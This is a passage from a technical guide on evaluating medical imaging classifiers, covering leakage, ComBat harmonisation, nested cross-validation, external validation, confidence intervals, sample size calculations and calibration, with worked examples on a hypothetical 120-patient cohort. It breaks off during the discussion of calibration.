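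Vabalas and colleagues also tested the effect of restricting only feature selection or only tuning to the training data. When they tuned on the training data but selected features using everyone's data, a large bias remained at every sample size. When they selected features on the training data but tuned using everyone's data, the bias was much smaller. It was significant at 56% of the sample sizes for the more complex model and at 2% for the simpler one. They caution that tuning could matter more in models that rely less on feature selection, such as many deep networks that read the image directly.

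The same paper contains a survey of 55 studies that used machine learning to distinguish autistic from non-autistic people. The median study had 80 participants. Larger studies tended to report lower accuracy (correlation −0.70). Leakage is a plausible cause, but probably not the only one, because small studies with poor results are also less likely to be published.

### Harmonising scanners with ComBat

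Two scanners can give different measurements for the same patient. ComBat, a method that geneticists first used to correct differences between laboratory batches, is a popular remedy. It estimates how far each scanner shifts each feature up or down, and how much it stretches or compresses the spread, then reverses both:

harmonised value = (value − expected value − scanner shift) / scanner scale + expected value

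ComBat estimates the expected value with a regression on characteristics such as age and sex, which the user lists as covariates so that ComBat preserves their effects. It also pools information across features to stabilize the estimates for scanners with few patients.

Leaving out the covariates and that pooling, suppose that an organ's volume in the example cohort averages 50 ml on scanner A (standard deviation 5 ml) and 56 ml on scanner B (standard deviation 10 ml). The average over all 120 patients is 52 ml. A patient one standard deviation above their scanner's average has a volume of 55 ml on scanner A or 66 ml on scanner B. ComBat moves both volumes to about 59 ml.

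ComBat can cause data leakage in two ways. The simpler one occurs when researchers estimate its shifts and scales on all patients before splitting them into training and test sets. *Efficacy of MRI data harmonization in the age of machine learning* demonstrates this leakage in a model that predicts age from scans of 1,740 healthy people at 36 sites. It also offers a version of ComBat that runs as a step in the machine-learning pipeline, so the software fits it only on the training data in each split. *Early detection of Alzheimer's disease via multimodal MRI and machine learning* follows the correct order in a diagnostic study, fitting ComBat, normalisation and feature selection on the training patients and applying the results unchanged to the test patients.

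ComBat removes any difference between scanners that a covariate doesn't explain. If one hospital scanned mostly patients and the other mostly healthy people, the effect of the disease looks like an effect of the scanner, and ComBat removes it. Researchers prevent this by adding the diagnosis as a covariate. But ComBat then needs each test patient's diagnosis to correct that patient's scan, and in a clinic the classifier is supposed to supply the diagnosis.

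In *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2024), Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues measured both effects in people with dementia or milder cognitive impairment and in healthy controls. To link disease to site, they took 100 patients and 10 controls from one site, and 10 patients and 100 controls from another. In a second experiment, each site had equal numbers of patients and controls.

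| Method | AUC, disease linked to site | AUC, disease not linked to site |
|---|---|---|
| No harmonisation | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| ComBat fitted on everyone, diagnosis as covariate | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| ComBat fitted on training patients, diagnosis as covariate | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| ComBat fitted on training patients, no diagnosis | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| PrettYharmonize | 0.84 | 0.71 |

When ComBat was not given the diagnosis, it removed much of the disease signal in the linked data. When disease and site were not linked, no method improved on pooling the scans. PrettYharmonize, the method Nieto and colleagues propose, harmonises each test patient's data twice, once as if the patient had the disease and once as if not. It makes a prediction from each version and trains a second model to combine the two. It does not need the patient's true diagnosis. On simulated data that contained only a site effect, it reduced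 accuracy from 75–83% to 52–59%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Its AUC of 0.84 on the dementia data is less reassuring, because the test patients came from the same two sites with the same imbalance. A model that partly recognised the site would also score well on them.

In the example cohort, 35% of patients on scanner A and 30% of those on scanner B have the disease, so disease and scanner are almost unlinked. The developers could use ComBat without giving it the diagnosis and lose little, but on this evidence they would also gain little. Leaving ComBat out would let the classifier classify scans from the first patient at a new hospital, because ComBat needs a sample of patients from each scanner before it can correct anyone's scan.

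ComBat also has technical limits. *Neuroharmony* reports that ComBat reduced but did not eliminate scanner differences in a test on 15,026 healthy people and 62 scanners. This was probably because a few measurements had two peaks in their distribution, which ComBat's shifting and stretching cannot remove. *Effects of MRI scanner manufacturers in classification tasks with deep learning models* reports that a variant of ComBat produced blur and artefacts when applied to whole images instead of extracted features.

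### Nested cross-validation on the example cohort

With 120 patients, holding back 20% for a single test would leave 24 test patients, of whom only 8 would have the disease. Cross-validation uses the cohort more economically by testing every patient once, each time with a model that other patients trained. Nested cross-validation adds an inner round of cross-validation for tuning, so that the patients who choose the settings are never the ones who measure the performance. For the example classifier, it would run as follows:

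1. Divide the 120 patients into five outer folds of 24. Give each fold 8 diseased and 16 healthy patients, with 16 patients from scanner A and 8 from scanner B.
2. Set one outer fold aside. The other 96 patients are the training patients.
3. Divide the 96 training patients into four inner folds of 24.
4. For each candidate setting, train on three inner folds and score the fourth, rotating until each has had its turn. Fit normalisation, harmonisation and feature selection afresh on the 72 patients in use each time.
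5. Choose the setting with the highest average AUC in the inner folds.
6. Repeat every step on all 96 training patients with that setting, and apply the resulting model once to the 24 patients set aside in step 2.
7. Go back to step 2 and set aside the next outer fold, until all five have had a turn.
8. Calculate performance from the 120 predictions.
9. Run steps 3 to 6 on all 120 patients, without the final test, to build the model that will go into use.

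If the developers try six settings (10, 20 or 40 features, each with a weak or strong penalty on complicated models), each outer fold takes 24 inner training runs and one final run. The whole evaluation therefore takes 125 runs, and the model in step 9 takes another 25. The predictions add up to the cohort's original two-by-two table.

| Outer fold | Setting chosen | Diseased patients found, of 8 | False alarms, of 16 |
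|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 features, strong penalty | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 20 features, strong penalty | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 features, weak penalty | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 features, strong penalty | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 40 features, strong penalty | 6 | 6 |
| All | | 34 of 40 | 24 of 80 |

The chosen setting differs between folds, which is allowed because nested cross-validation measures how well the whole procedure works. The hospital would not use any of the models in the table, but a final model trained on all 120 patients instead of 96, so the estimate is if anything slightly pessimistic. Frequent changes of setting do suggest that the cohort is too small to show which one is best. The number of diseased patients found also ranges from 6 to 8 of 8 across folds, which suggests that the overall sensitivity is uncertain.

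The 25% threshold causes no leakage here because the developers based it on the acceptable number of false alarms, not on the results. If they had searched the 120 predictions for the threshold with the best sensitivity and specificity, they would have tuned the model on its test patients. Calculating the AUC from all 120 pooled scores, as in the example, compares scores from five models, and those scores may not be on quite the same scale. Many researchers therefore calculate an AUC in each fold and average the five.

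The bootstrap is the main alternative. The developers draw 120 patients at random from the cohort with replacement, so some appear several times and about 44 not at all. They carry out all the development steps on this sample and measure the resulting model's performance on both the sample and the original cohort. The difference is the optimism, the amount by which testing a model on its own training patients overstates its performance. After a few hundred repetitions, they subtract the average optimism from the final model's performance on its own training patients. If that model had an AUC of 0.95 on the cohort and the average optimism was 0.10, the corrected AUC would be 0.85. Whenever the developers split a bootstrap sample for tuning, they must keep copies of the same patient together to prevent leakage.

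Either method would justify a "yes" to PROBAST+AI's question on repeating all development steps. Nested cross-validation is still unusual in some fields. *CT and MRI radiomics of bone and soft-tissue sarcomas*, a review of 55 studies of models that use features from scans, found that 34 used some form of internal validation, but only five of those used nested cross-validation.

### Freeze the model, then test it elsewhere

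All of this is internal validation, because every patient comes from the cohort that produced the model. Moons and colleagues define external validation as measuring performance in participants whose data were not used to develop or internally validate the model. Before external validation starts, the developers should freeze the model by fixing the network's parameters, the selected features, the means and standard deviations for normalisation, any harmonisation values, the threshold and the software version. They then run the frozen model on the new hospital's patients and report the result before they adjust anything, even if they later recalibrate the probabilities for that hospital. If they improve the model after seeing the new results, those patients become development data, and a fair test needs another set of patients.

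Developers should also check that their external test data do not overlap with the training data. Duong and colleagues trained models on one public tumour collection and tested them on a second, but found that the second contained many slices from the first. They had to remove every linked image before testing. Lekadir and colleagues' practical steps for external evaluation include a yes-or-no confirmation that no evaluation data were used in training.

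#### Models that learn the hospital

External validation can reveal shortcut learning, in which a model relies on something that separates the classes in one dataset but has nothing to do with the disease. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) gives a classic example, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and Indiana University. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the X-rays at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai data together had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 in Indiana.

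Much of the joint network's AUC of 0.931 came from telling the two hospitals apart. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate reached 0.861 on the same mixed test set. When Zech and colleagues tested the joint network on one hospital at a time, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as networks trained on that hospital alone. Another network correctly identified the source hospital for more than 99.9% of X-rays from each.

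They then built artificial cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each training hospital, and varied how common pneumonia was at each. When it was equally common at both, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its internal test. When it was about ten times as common at one of them, the internal AUC rose but the AUC in Indiana did not. This is strong evidence for the shortcut because the cohorts were designed to differ in nothing else. The size of the original drop is less certain, since Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the three hospitals' labels came from different methods.

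Any study that combines sources can easily check its data with the rule that ignores the X-ray. In the example cohort, ranking patients by scanner alone gives an AUC of 0.525, barely better than chance, so learning to recognise the scanner would hardly help the classifier. If 36 of the 40 diseased patients had been on scanner A, and the two scanners had still examined 80 and 40 patients, the AUC would have been 0.675. Part of a classifier's AUC of 0.85 might then come from recognising the scanner.

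Recent public datasets still have this weakness. In the tumour collection that Duong and colleagues audited, nearly all the healthy scans came from different sources from the tumour scans. A simple classifier given only each image's width, height, shape and colour format distinguished scans with tumours from those without with 91.8% accuracy, against 75% for always answering "tumour". Duong and colleagues also covered the tumour in the test images with a uniform patch, and one classifier's accuracy in naming the tumour type fell only from 87.3% to 84.7%. The patch still showed the tumour's location and size, which partly explains this result, but the classifiers evidently made little use of the tumour's appearance.

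Duong and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish three tumour types using images from one source. Accuracy was 80% or more on new patients from that source, but only 36 to 39% on images from another source, where guessing would give 33%. Bad labels may explain some of the drop, since the curator of the public collection had meant to replace the second source's images of one tumour type because of labelling problems. Even so, the cross-validated accuracy did not predict such a large drop.

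Performance can also drop within a single hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) studied a network that detected covid-19 on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on test patients from the original dataset (February 2020 to February 2021) and 0.67 on a second dataset from the same institution that continued until January 2022. Patients scanned at the same hospital next year would therefore be a useful test of the example classifier, though a less demanding one than patients from a hospital with different scanners, staff and referral patterns.

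### Testing against known sources of variation

An external test shows whether a classifier's performance changed, but often not why. Robustness tests can help find the cause because they vary one thing at a time. FUTURE-AI recommends listing the sources of variation, training on representative data and testing against those sources, but it sets no pass mark for these steps.

Making the list takes the least work of any step, but it depends on people who know the clinic. Lekadir and colleagues suggest including differences in equipment and calibration, scanning protocols, operators' experience and fatigue, image noise, patient movement, and the poorer scans that busy emergency departments produce. For the example classifier, the obvious entry is the second scanner, and others might be a change in slice thickness or patients who cannot hold their breath.

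Representative training data are harder to get, because 120 patients cannot cover every combination. Developers can add altered copies of the training scans, for example with extra noise or a slight rotation. They should split the patients first and alter only the training scans, because otherwise an altered copy of a test scan can end up in training.

Developers can start by comparing scanners in the data they already have. Suppose that the 34 diseased patients the classifier detected were 25 of the 28 scanned on scanner A and 9 of the 12 scanned on scanner B, and that it correctly cleared 38 of 52 healthy patients on A and 18 of 28 on B. Sensitivity is then 89% on A and 75% on B, and specificity is 73% and 64%. These groups are too small to prove that the classifier is worse on B, but the differences are reason enough to collect more scans from B. The developers could also train on scanner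 A alone and test on all 40 patients from scanner B, which imitates use at a new hospital more closely than cross-validation with both scanners in every fold.

#### Repeat scans and degraded images

A repeatability test scans the same people twice, close enough together that the disease cannot have changed, and compares the two outputs. The AUC gives little information about repeatability because it measures only ranking. Suppose 20 volunteers have two scans each, and the differences between their two probabilities average zero with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. About 95% of repeat scans would then fall within 12 points of the first. A patient with a probability of 30% on one scan could easily have 20% on the next, on the other side of the 25% threshold. The developers should report how many volunteers crossed the threshold between scans, since crossing it would change their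 care.

Where repeat scans are impractical, developers can add noise or blur to the test images in steps and record the frozen model's performance at each level. This takes little work and shows roughly where the model begins to fail, but it only covers the kinds of damage that the developers thought of. If they had added the same noise to the training scans, a good result would show little about how the model handles other kinds of damage, such as movement. Lekadir and colleagues mention simulated artefacts alongside real repeat scans and scans from several manufacturers. The real scans are better evidence.

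#### Changing the random seed

Training a neural network involves chance, for example in the starting parameters and the order of the patient data. A number called the random seed determines these choices. Developers who train each model only once cannot tell whether a small difference between two models is due to chance.

Li and Oluwadare's results show the risk. In their original experiment, one network scored higher than another (94.6% to 93.9%) when they split the data by patient but lower (97.7% to 98.2%) when they split it by slice, so leakage appeared to change which model was better. When they repeated the experiment with three new ways of dividing the patients and two new training seeds, both networks still scored higher with the slice split, but the ranking no longer reversed. For the example classifier, the equivalent test would be running the whole nested cross-validation several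 times with new folds and seeds and reporting the spread. Choosing the best run would be another form of tuning on the test patients.

#### Errors in the reference standard

The tests described so far depend on correct labels. PROBAST+AI asks whether researchers defined the outcome appropriately and determined it in the same way for every participant. A study would fail the second point if patients with a suspicious scan had a biopsy while the others had only a follow-up visit, because the two methods miss different cases.

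The effect of wrong labels depends on whether the classifier makes the same mistakes. Suppose 4 of the 40 patients with a "disease" label are in fact healthy, and these errors have nothing to do with how the scan looks. A classifier with a true sensitivity of 85% and specificity of 70% would flag 85% of the 36 who are ill and 30% of the 4 who are healthy. Its measured sensitivity would be 79.5%, lower than its true sensitivity. If the wrong labels instead reflect one radiologist's habits that the classifier has also learned, its measured performance will be too high.

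Software can help find suspicious labels but cannot determine whether they are correct. Duong and colleagues flagged 28 of 6,997 images for which their models confidently disagreed with the label. They could check 19 of these against the original annotations, which supported the existing label in 15 cases and the models in 4. Comparing the public collection directly with its source was more productive, revealing 13 images with the wrong tumour type. In a cohort of 120, a second expert can feasibly read every scan without seeing the first labels or the classifier's output. The developers can then recalculate performance against each expert separately, which is one way to follow FUTURE-AI's suggestion to test with different annotators.

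## How many patients are needed, and how uncertain the results are

Splitting the data by patient and freezing the model protect a study against bias, but not against imprecision, which comes from chance in which patients took part.

Both parts of PROBAST+AI include the question "Was there evidence that the sample size was reasonable?" Moons and colleagues give no minimum number in their article but refer to recent methods for calculating one, so an assessor has to look for a calculation or another justification and judge whether it is sound. For model development, the assessor compares the numbers of patients with and without the disease to the number of predictors the developers tried. For model evaluation, the assessor judges whether the test set was large enough to give usefully narrow intervals around the results.

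The sample size question fits a little awkwardly in the evaluation part, where the answers feed into a risk-of-bias rating, because a small test set does not by itself bias an estimate.

### Intervals for the example classifier

Suppose for now that the 120 patients in the example cohort were a separate test set for a frozen model. The classifier found 34 of the 40 diseased patients, a sensitivity of 85%, but another 40 diseased patients from the same population might have given 80% or 90%. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of studies. For a proportion such as sensitivity, a good choice is the Wilson interval:

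limits = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed proportion, n the number of patients, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.85 and n = 40, the limits are (0.898 ± 0.121) / 1.096, or 71% and 93%. At the lower limit, the classifier would miss nearly three in ten diseased patients, and at the upper limit fewer than one in ten. The specificity of 70%, measured in 80 healthy patients, has a 95% interval of 59% to 79%.

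The AUC needs a different formula because it compares pairs of patients. Hanley and McNeil published a widely used one in 1982:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₂ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁ × n₂)

SE is the standard error, A is the AUC, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of diseased and healthy patients, Q₁ is A/(2 − A) and Q₂ is 2A²/(1 + A). For an AUC of 0.85 with 40 diseased and 80 healthy patients, the numerator is 5.40 and the denominator is 3,200, so the standard error is 0.041. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval of 0.77 to 0.93.

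The choice of method for calculating a confidence interval matters most in small samples. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) built a simulated population from the outputs of each of 19 models on each of 12 image classification tasks, so that they knew each model's true performance. They drew thousands of test sets of different sizes and counted how often each method's interval contained the true value. With 10 patients, the Wilson interval for accuracy did so about 95% of the time, against 91% for the percentile bootstrap, which resamples the test patients. Beyond 25 patients the difference hardly mattered. The textbook interval, the observed proportion ± 1.96 standard errors, performed poorly. If a classifier found all 12 of 12 diseased patients, the textbook interval would be 100% to 100%, while Wilson's would be 76% to 100%.

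For measures such as the AUC, André and colleagues found the percentile bootstrap the most dependable method across settings, although it is not the default in SciPy, a popular Python library. They traced most of the failures in classification to test sets with classes of very unequal size. They warn that all these methods assume independent observations. Counting several scans of one patient as separate cases would generally make the confidence interval too narrow.

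### Subgroups are much less certain

Guidelines ask for results by subgroup, and subgroups are where small cohorts give out first. In the example cohort, the classifier seemed to do worse on scanner B:

| | Scanner A | Scanner B |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients found | 25 of 28 (89%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| 95% interval for sensitivity | 73% to 96% | 47% to 91% |
| Healthy patients cleared | 38 of 52 (73%) | 18 of 28 (64%) |
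| 95% interval for specificity | 60% to 83% | 46% to 79% |

If the classifier had found one more patient on scanner B (10 of 12), the interval would have been 55% to 95%. The two sensitivities differ by 14 percentage points. Newcombe's method, which combines the two Wilson intervals, gives a range for the true difference from 43 points in favour of scanner A to 9 points in favour of scanner B. That range includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. The developers cannot conclude from this that the classifier works equally well on both scanners, although readers often interpret such results that way.

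Estimating a sensitivity of 85% to within about 10 points takes 49 diseased patients. At scanner B's rate of disease, that means about 160 patients from that scanner, four times as many as it contributed to the cohort. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between the scanners as large as the observed one, the developers would need about 110 diseased patients per scanner. Splitting further by sex or age would leave some groups with three or four diseased patients, too few for a percentage to mean much.

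### Why cross-validated results need different intervals

The same 120 patients were used for both training and testing. Each of five models was trained on 96 patients and scored the other 24, so any two models shared 72 training patients, and each patient helped train the four models that did not score them. The 120 results are therefore not independent, although Wilson's formula assumes they are. They also describe the average outcome of a training procedure, whereas the hospital would use one particular model.

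Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, set out the mathematics for repeated random splitting, in which researchers divide the cohort into training and test patients K times and average the results:

variance of the average = σ²/K + τ × (K − 1)/K

In this formula, σ² is the variance of the result from a single split, and τ is the covariance between the results of two splits, which arises because the splits reuse the same patients. As the number of splits K grows, σ²/K shrinks towards zero but τ remains. A common approximation sets τ to σ² times the share of patients in the test set.

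Suppose the developers of the example classifier made five random splits, each with 24 test patients, and found an average accuracy of 75%. The standard error of a single split is at least 8.8 percentage points, because chance affects which patients are tested. If the five splits were independent, the standard error of the average would be 4.0 points. With the approximation for τ, it is 5.3 points, so the interval widens from about ±8 points to ±10.

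Developers often use the spread between folds as an error bar instead, which makes the problem worse. The sensitivities in the example's five folds were 88%, 100%, 75%, 88% and 75%, which gives a standard error of 4.7 points. Treating the 40 diseased patients as an independent sample gives 5.6 points, and even that doesn't account for the overlap between training sets. In *Cross-validation failure*, a 2018 study of brain imaging, Gaël Varoquaux found errors of around ±10 percentage points with 100 samples and reported that the standard error across folds strongly underestimates them.

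*Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* (Flint and colleagues, 2021) shows how misleading small samples can be. Using MRI scans from 1,868 people, the researchers trained a model that distinguished people with depression from healthy people with 61% accuracy. When they repeated this on small random samples of the same people, accuracy reached as high as 95% with 20 people and 75% with 100. A field in which many teams run small studies and publish the best ones will therefore report impressive accuracy for a weak classifier. Flint and colleagues found that larger test sets protected against this, but larger datasets alone did not.

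Repeating the splits helps. The approximation for τ implies that 20 splits, each with 20% of patients in the test set, are as informative as a single test set about four times as large. In experiments on real data, Eve and colleagues found gains of up to about 11 times. This is a good reason for the example developers to repeat the nested cross-validation with new folds and average the results. However, repetition does not supply an interval, because no simple formula gives an unbiased estimate of the variance from the splits' own results. It also cannot correct for a cohort that does not resemble future patients. The developers could still report the Wilson interval of 71% to 93% if they say that it treats the predictions as independent and is probably too narrow.

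### Patients needed to test a finished model

An external validation study avoids most of these complications because the model is fixed and the patients are new, but it still needs enough patients. A common rule of thumb is at least 100 patients with the disease and 100 without, which would mean 300 patients at the example hospital's rate of disease. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, treat this only as a starting point, because precision also depends on the model and on how widely its predictions are spread. They propose choosing how narrow the interval should be for each of four measures, calculating the sample size each one requires, and using the largest.

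The table applies their method to the example classifier, assuming that a third of patients have the disease, the true AUC is 0.85 and the probabilities are correct.

| Measure | Target 95% interval | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| Observed cases divided by predicted cases | About 0.9 to 1.1 | About 770 |
| Calibration slope, which shows whether predictions are too extreme | 0.85 to 1.15 | About 770 |
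| AUC | 0.80 to 0.90 | 262 |
| Net benefit at the 25% threshold, as a share of the maximum | 0.55 to 0.75 | About 270 |

The figure for the slope is also based on the assumption that the predictions, expressed as log-odds, follow bell curves of equal width in diseased and healthy patients. Riley and colleagues recommend the targets for the AUC and the slope, but say the target for observed and predicted cases should depend on the setting. For net benefit, they suggest an interval that at least excludes zero. In the example, fewer than ten patients would be enough to meet that target, which is too few for the formula to give a meaningful result, so the table uses a stricter one.

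The study needs about 770 patients by this method, more than six times the example cohort, mainly because calibration is harder to measure than ranking. The number also depends on the assumptions. If the true AUC were 0.77, the bottom of its current interval, the AUC target alone would take 383 patients. If only 5% of patients had the disease, as in the second hospital, it would take about 1,200. André and colleagues' simulations give similar figures. In classification, a typical interval 0.1 wide took about 250 test cases, and for the AUC even 1,000 did not narrow the interval to 0.05. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many patients.

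Riley and colleagues give a real example of a study with far fewer participants than it needed. Another team built a model that used brain imaging and other signals to predict pain intensity in people with chronic low back pain, and tested it on 53 participants. The model explained 40% of the variation in pain, with an interval of 20% to 60%. Estimating that share to within 5 percentage points would require 886 participants.

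These calculations apply to a neural network as well as to a simple regression, because they depend only on the finished model's predictions. Calculating how many patients it takes to build a model is harder.

### Patients needed to build a regression model

For many years, developers relied on a rule of ten patients with the disease for each predictor. The example cohort has 40 diseased patients, so this rule would allow four predictors. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2020), in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model*, consider it too simple and replace it with four calculations. The largest result is the minimum sample size. For a regression model with ten predictor parameters and a third of patients diseased, the calculations give:

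| Requirement | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| Estimate the overall share of diseased patients to within 5 percentage points | 342 |
| Keep the average error in predicted probabilities to 5 percentage points | 485 |
| Keep overfitting small enough that predictions need only 10% shrinkage | 398 |
| Keep the model's apparent fit close to its true fit | 244 |

Shrinkage means pulling predictions back towards the average, because a model that has overfitted gives probabilities that are too close to 0% and 100%. The formula for this requirement is:

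n = P / [(S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S)]

P is the number of parameters and S is the target shrinkage factor, here 0.9. R² is the Cox-Snell R-squared, which measures how much of the variation in the outcome the predictors explain. For a yes-or-no outcome, its maximum is below 1 (0.72 when a third of patients have the disease). With R² set at 0.2, the denominator is −0.1 × ln(0.778), or 0.0251, so a model with ten parameters needs 10/0.0251, or 398 patients. The formula also reproduces Riley and colleagues' worked example, in which a model with 20 parameters and an R² of 0.1 needs 1,698 patients.

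By the same formula, 120 patients can support about three parameters (120 × 0.0251). The requirement on average error allows only two, and 120 patients are too few to meet the requirement on the overall share of disease, whatever the number of parameters. The R² of 0.2 is deliberately cautious, as Riley and colleagues advise. Under the same bell-curve assumption, an AUC of 0.85 would correspond to an R² of about 0.32, and the cohort would then support five parameters.

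The count includes every parameter the developers considered, not only those left in the final model. This is a serious problem for models built on measurements from scans. If the example developers began with 1,000 features and kept 10, the formula would give a sample size of about 40,000 patients. That figure overstates the need, because the formula is for ordinary regression, and developers with many features normally use penalties that shrink the predictions during training. But Riley and colleagues caution that the right amount of shrinkage is hard to estimate from a small cohort, so penalties are least reliable when overfitting is worst.

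An assessor using PROBAST+AI would probably answer "no" to the sample size question for the example study, both for development and for evaluation. In *Importance of sample size on the quality and utility* (2025), published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Riley and colleagues report that most AI studies give no reason for their sample size and that many use datasets too small for training or testing. They also argue that at least three of the ten Good Machine Learning Practice principles relate directly to sample size.

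### Why neural networks need another approach

The regression formula does not work for neural networks because it counts parameters. It would require about 40 million patients for a modest network with a million parameters, yet developers train useful networks on far fewer because the parameters do not act as a million separate predictors. Many networks begin with parameters learned from other images, and developers limit overfitting by stopping training early or penalizing large parameter values. How much each of these helps depends on the task, so no simple count can replace the number of parameters in the formula.

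*Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology* notes that machine-learning methods, such as neural networks, typically need larger datasets than regression because they can model more complicated relationships, and that it is harder to determine how much data they need. Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), who reviewed rules of thumb, formulas and simulation methods, call the minimum sample size for development "a critical and unresolved challenge". Developers currently have three partial substitutes for a formula.

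#### Learning curves

A learning curve plots performance against the number of training patients. Developers train the model on subsets of increasing size, test each version on patients it has not seen, fit a curve and extend it to larger samples. Suppose the example classifier averages an AUC of 0.76 when trained on 24 patients, 0.81 on 48 and 0.85 on 96. The curve 0.94 − 0.88/√n fits these averages and predicts an AUC of 0.91 with 1,000 patients. But the curve 0.88 − 2.88/n fits almost as well and predicts that the AUC will never exceed 0.88. With so few patients, developers cannot tell which curve is right, and the decision to collect more scans may depend on the answer.

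Learning curves are more dependable when they come from large datasets. In *Empirical Sample Size Determination for Popular Classification Algorithms in Clinical Research*, Silvey and Liu (2024) fitted them to 16 clinical datasets, each with at least 70,000 patients. In the published version, logistic regression needed a median of 696 patients to come within 0.02 of the AUC it reached on the full dataset, and neural networks needed 12,298. The data were tabular, so these figures do not transfer directly to scans. CHEO Research Institute's *How much data is enough?* describes a sample size calculator built in a similar way, from models trained on subsets of 13 large healthcare datasets.

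For images, developers can use a large public collection similar to their own. *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2026) has a suitable design. It trains networks on separate samples of 100 to 3,000 chest images, five at each size, and tests them on 21,348 images from other patients. Because the test set is so large, almost all the variation in results between samples comes from which patients were used for training. Developers cannot measure this variation with a cohort of 120 patients.

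#### Simulation and stability checks

To choose a sample size by simulation, developers specify how the predictors relate to the disease, generate artificial cohorts of different sizes, and run their whole training procedure on each. They then test every model on a very large artificial population and choose the smallest cohort size at which performance is acceptable in most runs. This works for any type of model, but the reliability of the result depends on how accurate the assumed relationship is, and realistic artificial scans are much harder to produce than artificial blood results.

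To check stability, developers retrain the model on a few hundred bootstrap samples of the real cohort and record how each patient's probability changes. If one patient's probability ranges from 10% to 55% across these samples, the cohort is too small to support advice for that patient at a 25% threshold, even if the average AUC hardly changes. The check shows whether a cohort is too small, but not how many more patients would be enough. For regression models, *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (Riley, Collins and colleagues) describes how to calculate the expected precision of individual predictions for a chosen sample size.

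### Claims that one model beats another

Papers on new models usually compare them with existing ones, which requires even more precision than measuring a single model because the differences are often tiny. In *Confidence intervals uncovered*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024) examined all 221 papers on segmentation (software that outlines organs or lesions) from the 2023 MICCAI conference, a leading venue for medical image computing. Only one reported confidence intervals. The researchers reconstructed the missing intervals for 77 papers from the published averages and test set sizes. The median interval was 0.03 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, three times the median gap between the best and second-best models. In 65% of the papers, the second-best model's score lay inside the best model's interval.

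Such overlap does not prove that two models are equally good, because both were tested on the same images and tend to fail on the same difficult ones. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) took this into account when they extended the work to classifiers in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*. They calculated the probability, given the published results, that the second-best model was actually at least as good as the best one. Only the patients on whom the models disagree affect that probability.

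Suppose that, of the 120 patients in the example cohort, the classifier labels 90 correctly, a rival labels 87 correctly, and both are right on 78. The classifier alone is then right on 12 patients and the rival alone on 9. If the developers had no prior reason to favour either, the probability that the rival is at least as good is 26%. To bring that probability below 5% with the same 21 disagreements, the classifier would need to be right on 15 and the rival on 6, a gap of 7.5 percentage points in accuracy.

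Among 43 classification papers from the same conference that reported enough information, 86% had a probability above 5% of falsely claiming to outperform another model, and 58% had one above 30%. The median gap in accuracy between the top two models was 1 percentage point, and the median test set had 500 images. Christodoulou and colleagues estimate that supporting a claim based on a 1-point gap would take at least eight times as many images, or about 4,000. Only 13% of the conference's classification papers included a statistical test.

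The exact percentages are less certain than the overall conclusion, because the papers did not report how often both models were right. Christodoulou and colleagues estimated this from five models on 12 other imaging tasks, and their conclusion held when they used higher and lower values. Authors could make such estimates unnecessary by publishing four numbers for each comparison: the number of patients classified correctly by both models, by only the new model, by only the old model, and by neither.

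## Calibrated probabilities and uncertainty for the single patient

Comparisons between models mostly concern which patients each model labels correctly. A doctor who reads "30%" also needs to know whether about 30 in 100 patients with that score have the disease, and whether the same classifier, trained on slightly different patients, would have given this patient 10%. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, a review of AI for Alzheimer's disease, treats calibration, which concerns groups of patients, separately from uncertainty quantification, which describes how much to rely on one patient's prediction.

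### From the average to the full curve

Van Calster and colleagues arrange calibration in four increasingly strict levels. At the lowest level, the average predicted probability equals the observed frequency of disease. The usual measure is the ratio of observed to expected cases:

O/E = number of patients with the disease / sum of the predicted probabilities

A ratio above 1 means that the model underestimates the disease overall, and a ratio below 1 means that it overestimates it. Suppose the developers of the example classifier sort their 120 patients by predicted probability and divide them into five groups of 24:

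| Group | Average predicted probability | Expected cases | Observed cases | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.5 | 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 7% | 1.7 | 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 22% | 5.3 | 6 | 25% |
| 4 | 55% | 13.2 | 12 | 50% |
| 5 | 88% | 21.1 | 19 | 79% |
| All | 35% | 41.8 | 40 | 33% |

The classifier's probabilities are too low in the bottom three groups and too high in the top two. These errors largely cancel, so the O/E looks excellent at 40/41.8, or 0.96.

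The next level checks the spread of the probabilities as well as their average. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and fits a regression to the patients' outcomes:

log-odds of disease = a + b × predicted log-odds

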